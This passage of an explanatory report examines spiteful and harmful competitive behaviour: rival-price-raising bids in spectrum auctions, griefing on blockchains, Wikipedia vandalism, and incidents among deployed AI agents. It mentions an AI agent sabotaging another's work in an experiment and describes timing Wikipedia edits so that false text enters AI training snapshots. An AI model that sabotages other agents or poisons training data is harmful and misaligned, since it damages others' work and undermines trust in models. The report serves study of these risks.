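To test the theory of Macé and colleagues, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its absolute score and the other for beating its rivals, and then give both the queue test. If rewarding a model for beating rivals produces spite, the second copy should cancel more of the stranger's jobs than the first, even though it no longer has rivals to beat.

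## Harmful behaviour observed in real markets and networks

In markets and open networks, companies and individuals decide for themselves how to act, and outsiders have to guess at their motives. The stakes are often far higher than in an experiment, where the researcher decides who is able to harm whom. Some of the best-documented disputes concern auctions of radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile phone companies need.

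### How a safe bid raises a rival's price

Many countries have sold spectrum through a combinatorial clock auction. In the first stage, the auctioneer raises prices round by round, and companies say which package of frequencies they would buy at those prices, until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the second stage, companies submit sealed bids on as many packages as they like, within certain limits. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays the highest total that the other companies' bids could have reached if all the spectrum had been available to them, minus the total of those companies' winning bids.

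Suppose two identical blocks of spectrum are for sale, and A and B each value one block at 12 million and both at 20 million. If both bid honestly, each wins one block and pays 20 − 12 = 8 million. If A raises its bid for both blocks to 23 million, each bidder still wins one block, because the two single-block bids total 24 million, but B now pays 23 − 12 = 11 million. A still pays 8 million, because its price depends only on B's bids.

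A takes a risk if it doesn't know B's bids. If B had bid only 10 million for one block, A would have won both for 20 million and made no profit. The first stage can remove this risk. Aradhye and colleagues explain that a company can secure the package it asked for in its last round by bidding enough for it. If the first stage has accounted for all the spectrum, further bids only raise what others pay, so even a company with lexicographic spite would make them.

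### Three disputed auctions

The table shows the results of three such auctions, with prices in millions of the local currency. The price per megahertz (MHz) is only a rough guide because some frequencies are worth much more than others.

| Auction | Company | Spectrum | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2012 | Sunrise | 160 MHz | 482 | 3.0 |
| | Swisscom | 255 MHz | 360 | 1.4 |
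| | Orange | 160 MHz | 155 | 1.0 |
| Austria, 2013 | A1 Telekom | 140 MHz | 1,030 | 7.4 |
| | T-Mobile | 90 MHz | 654 | 7.3 |
| | Hutchison | 50 MHz | 330 | 6.6 |
| Israel, 2020 | Cellcom and partners | 130 MHz | 115 | 0.9 |
| | Pelephone | 130 MHz | 88 | 0.7 |
| | Partner and HOT Mobile | 130 MHz | 62 | 0.5 |

In Israel, Cellcom's group paid about 30% more than Pelephone. Cellcom's chief executive wrote on Twitter, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom appealed to a court on the grounds that the auction design allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. Aradhye and colleagues describe Cellcom's frequencies as inferior to Pelephone's, whereas Telecompaper's *Israeli mobile operators acquire 5G spectrum in tender* (2020) reports that all three groups received the same amount of spectrum. Both accounts could be right if the frequencies differed in quality. The auction's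 unusual features also complicate any comparison of prices. *Selling spectrum in the presence of shared networks* (2023) reports that operators that shared a network had to bid jointly, which caused them difficulties.

*Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (ComCom and OFCOM, 2012) shows that Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for much less spectrum, although 45 of Swisscom's 255 MHz were of an "unpaired" type that usually sells for very little. Sunrise also paid three times as much as Orange for the same total amount of spectrum, although more of Sunrise's was in the valuable low bands. Sunrise (2012) announced that it had considered a complaint but decided against it so that it could concentrate on building its network. A similar gap appeared in Canada in 2014, when Telus paid 1.14 billion Canadian dollars and Bell paid 570 million for similar packages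 (Stangel, 2016).

The evidence from Austria is better because the regulator, RTR, described the bids as well as the prices. RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) states that the three companies submitted more than 4,000 sealed bids. Over 65% of these bids were for the largest packages allowed, about half of all the frequencies, and had little chance of winning. The companies bid almost as much as the rules permitted on these packages, but at times only 60% to 70% of the limit on smaller ones. Without the bids on very large packages, the auction would have raised about €1 billion instead of €2 billion.

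Yet the three Austrian companies paid similar prices per MHz. A gap between winners' prices can show that one company was harmed more than another, but there may be no gap when all the companies drive up each other's prices.

### Fear, budgets and later advantage

Two of the Austrian companies challenged the result in court. They argued that the rules allowed a single bidder to buy half the spectrum, which could have left another company with nothing. They said this forced them to bid too much or try to knock out a rival first. Players in first-strike games similarly attack out of fear.

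RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) disputes this explanation. By round 58 of 72 in the first stage, the companies had reduced their demands enough to leave room for all three, and each could protect itself by raising its bid for its final package. A high bid for a large package offers no such protection. In the two-block example, A ends up with nothing only if B's bid for both blocks exceeds the sum of the two single bids. A can prevent this by raising its bid for one block, but not by raising its bid for both.

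RTR concedes that some bidders may have wanted to drive up their rivals' costs. It also points out that large packages can be valuable, since a company with more spectrum can run several technologies side by side, and A1 Telekom did win one. RTR was defending an auction it had helped to run, so its account isn't neutral, but the Austrian Administrative Court confirmed the result in December 2014.

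Budget limits can produce unequal prices even when no bidder is hostile. In *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, Janssen and Karamychev (2013) explain that a company that refuses to bid above its budget can't bid high on large packages, and those bids determine what its rivals pay. Suppose that A in the two-block example can't bid more than 14 million. B then pays only 14 − 12 = 2 million, while A still pays 8 million for an identical block. From the prices alone, A would appear to be the victim of an attack, although B bid honestly.

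Even bidders who deliberately raise a rival's price may be acting in their own interest, without valuing the rival's loss for its own sake. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, suggest that a rival that has paid more for its licences may face higher borrowing costs and compete less strongly afterwards. Managers may also want rivals to pay more because their superiors, who can't easily tell what spectrum is worth, judge them against what rivals paid. Janssen and Kasberger acknowledge that the observed bidding may have other explanations.

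The effect on collective welfare is also uncertain. The additional €1 billion in Austria was a loss to the companies but a gain to the state. Welfare falls if the spectrum goes to the wrong company. Janssen and Kasberger show that this can happen when strong bidders hide how much they want to avoid a higher price. In one of their examples, the misallocation destroys 20% of the possible value. They note that it is hard to tell whether real auctions were efficient, because that requires knowing how much each company valued each package.

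The next Swiss auction may give bidders less opportunity to use this tactic. The draft rules from ComCom, the Swiss communications commission, use a clock auction to allocate bandwidth and sealed bids only to decide positions within each band. If winners pay the final clock price, a company that keeps up its demand to hurt a rival also raises the price it pays itself. Sunrise's *Consultation responses on the draft tender documents* (2025) accepts the clock format but warns that an auction would tempt companies to bid strategically. Sunrise would rather have its existing licences extended, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger.

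### Griefing on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators lock up money as a stake and earn rewards for proposing and approving new blocks of transactions. A validator's rewards can depend on what others do. Griefing means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on others.

*PREStO* (2019), a framework for comparing blockchain protocols, measures the danger with the griefing factor:

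griefing factor = victim's loss / attacker's loss

The factor is infinite if the attacker loses nothing. Adding up all the victims' losses gives a factor for the whole network. An attack is worthwhile for an agent whose spite weight is above 1 divided by the factor.

*Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) calculates the losses for staking pools, which combine the money of many users. When an attacking pool and its victim each held 30% of the total stake, the attacker lost 0.4% and the victim 10.8%. The griefing factor is therefore 10.8/0.4 = 27, and a spite weight of just 0.04 would justify the attack. A victim with 25% of the stake lost a third less in percentage terms than one with 5%, but its total loss was more than three times as great because it was five times as large.

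The factor also depends on the attacker's position. The formulas in *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) imply that a validator can do the most damage per unit lost when its vote decides whether a group of transactions gets enough support. For such a validator, the factor grows as its stake shrinks, because it has less to lose.

Griefing doesn't require breaking any rules. On some blockchains, miners compete for rewards by buying computing power. *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies* (2021) proves that a miner who buys more than the equilibrium amount reduces its own profit and every other miner's. Suppose two miners share a reward of 100 in proportion to their spending. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and makes a profit of 25. If A spends 30 instead, its profit falls by about 0.45 and B's falls by about 4.5, so B loses 10 times as much as A (a griefing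 factor of 10). An observer can't tell whether A wanted to hurt B or overestimated how much computing power was worth buying.

Some griefing is profitable. The Lightning Network carries Bitcoin payments through channels in which users have locked up money, and users who forward payments earn fees. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) analyses an attacker who ties up all the capacity of a competitor's channels so that payments go through the attacker, who collects the fees. Under the standard contract, the attacker pays no penalty. The paper proposes a penalty proportional to the amount of money locked up and how long it stays locked, which makes the attack unprofitable if the penalty exceeds the fees gained. *PREStO* mentions another selfish motive, attacking one cryptocurrency to raise the value of others.

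All of these figures describe what an attacker could do. The pool attack, for example, uses a strategy that a program learned, not one observed on a live network. A high griefing factor means that attackers lose little compared with the harm they cause, not that attacks are common. Counting real attacks would be difficult because a validator that misses votes out of spite looks much like one whose computer has failed.

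### Vandalism on Wikipedia

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its public history of changes makes it possible to count bad edits. Editors can revert a bad edit, which restores an earlier version of the page. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) collected edits in 47 languages. Editors had reverted 7% to 8% of all edits and 28% of those by anonymous users. Since anonymous users made about 17% of all edits, the rate for registered users was roughly 4%, assuming the samples are comparable.

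The rate of vandalism may be well below the revert rate, because editors also revert honest mistakes, changes they disagree with, and their own edits. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 12,666 newcomers' edits that had been reverted within 48 hours, and found that the newcomers themselves had undone 11% of them, typically after about a minute. However, the revert rate also leaves out vandalism that nobody notices.

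Differences in revert rates are equally hard to interpret. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) studied 4.8 million edits to Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit. The revert rate was 19% for English and 3.7% for Swedish. English entries may attract more vandals or have more people checking them.

Both *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* and the 47-language study describe detectors that learn from past edits to recognise likely vandalism. The 47-language data record what text an edit added or removed, who made it and whether another editor reverted it. A detector trained on reverts learns to predict which edits other editors will reject, which isn't quite the same as recognising vandalism. It may flag anonymous users' edits too readily because editors revert them so often.

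Wikipedia editors undo most bad edits quickly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated how long this took on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by searching for comments that editors typically leave when they revert an edit. About 65% of reverts came within 30 minutes. In the study of newcomers, other editors took a median of 105 minutes to revert an edit, perhaps because a beginner's mistake is less obvious than an insult.

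False text on Wikipedia can end up in AI training data even if an editor quickly removes it, because AI developers train models on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia produces these snapshots on a fairly predictable schedule, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of when the snapshot copies a given page.

Revert counts are also a poor measure of lost welfare, because a joke on a page that nobody opens counts the same as a false drug dose that thousands of people read. Researchers cannot tell from these counts whether a vandal wanted to upset people, impress friends or promote a product.

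### Incidents among deployed AI agents

A deployed AI agent might damage another agent's work for several reasons. An operator may have instructed it to, as with an agent built to run scams. The damage may have been instrumental, helping the agent with some other task, as the sabotage did in Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks. The agent would count as apparently spiteful only if it gave something up to cause damage that nobody had requested and that served no further purpose.

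Investigators of such incidents could have better evidence than an auction regulator does, because an agent's instructions are in writing and its operator can log every action. They could check whether anyone had asked the agent to cause the damage and whether the agent stood to gain from it. But operators control the logs and may not publish them, and a failed attack may leave no victim to complain. Even with a complete list of incidents, calculating a rate of harm would require a count of the occasions when agents could have harmed one another but didn't.
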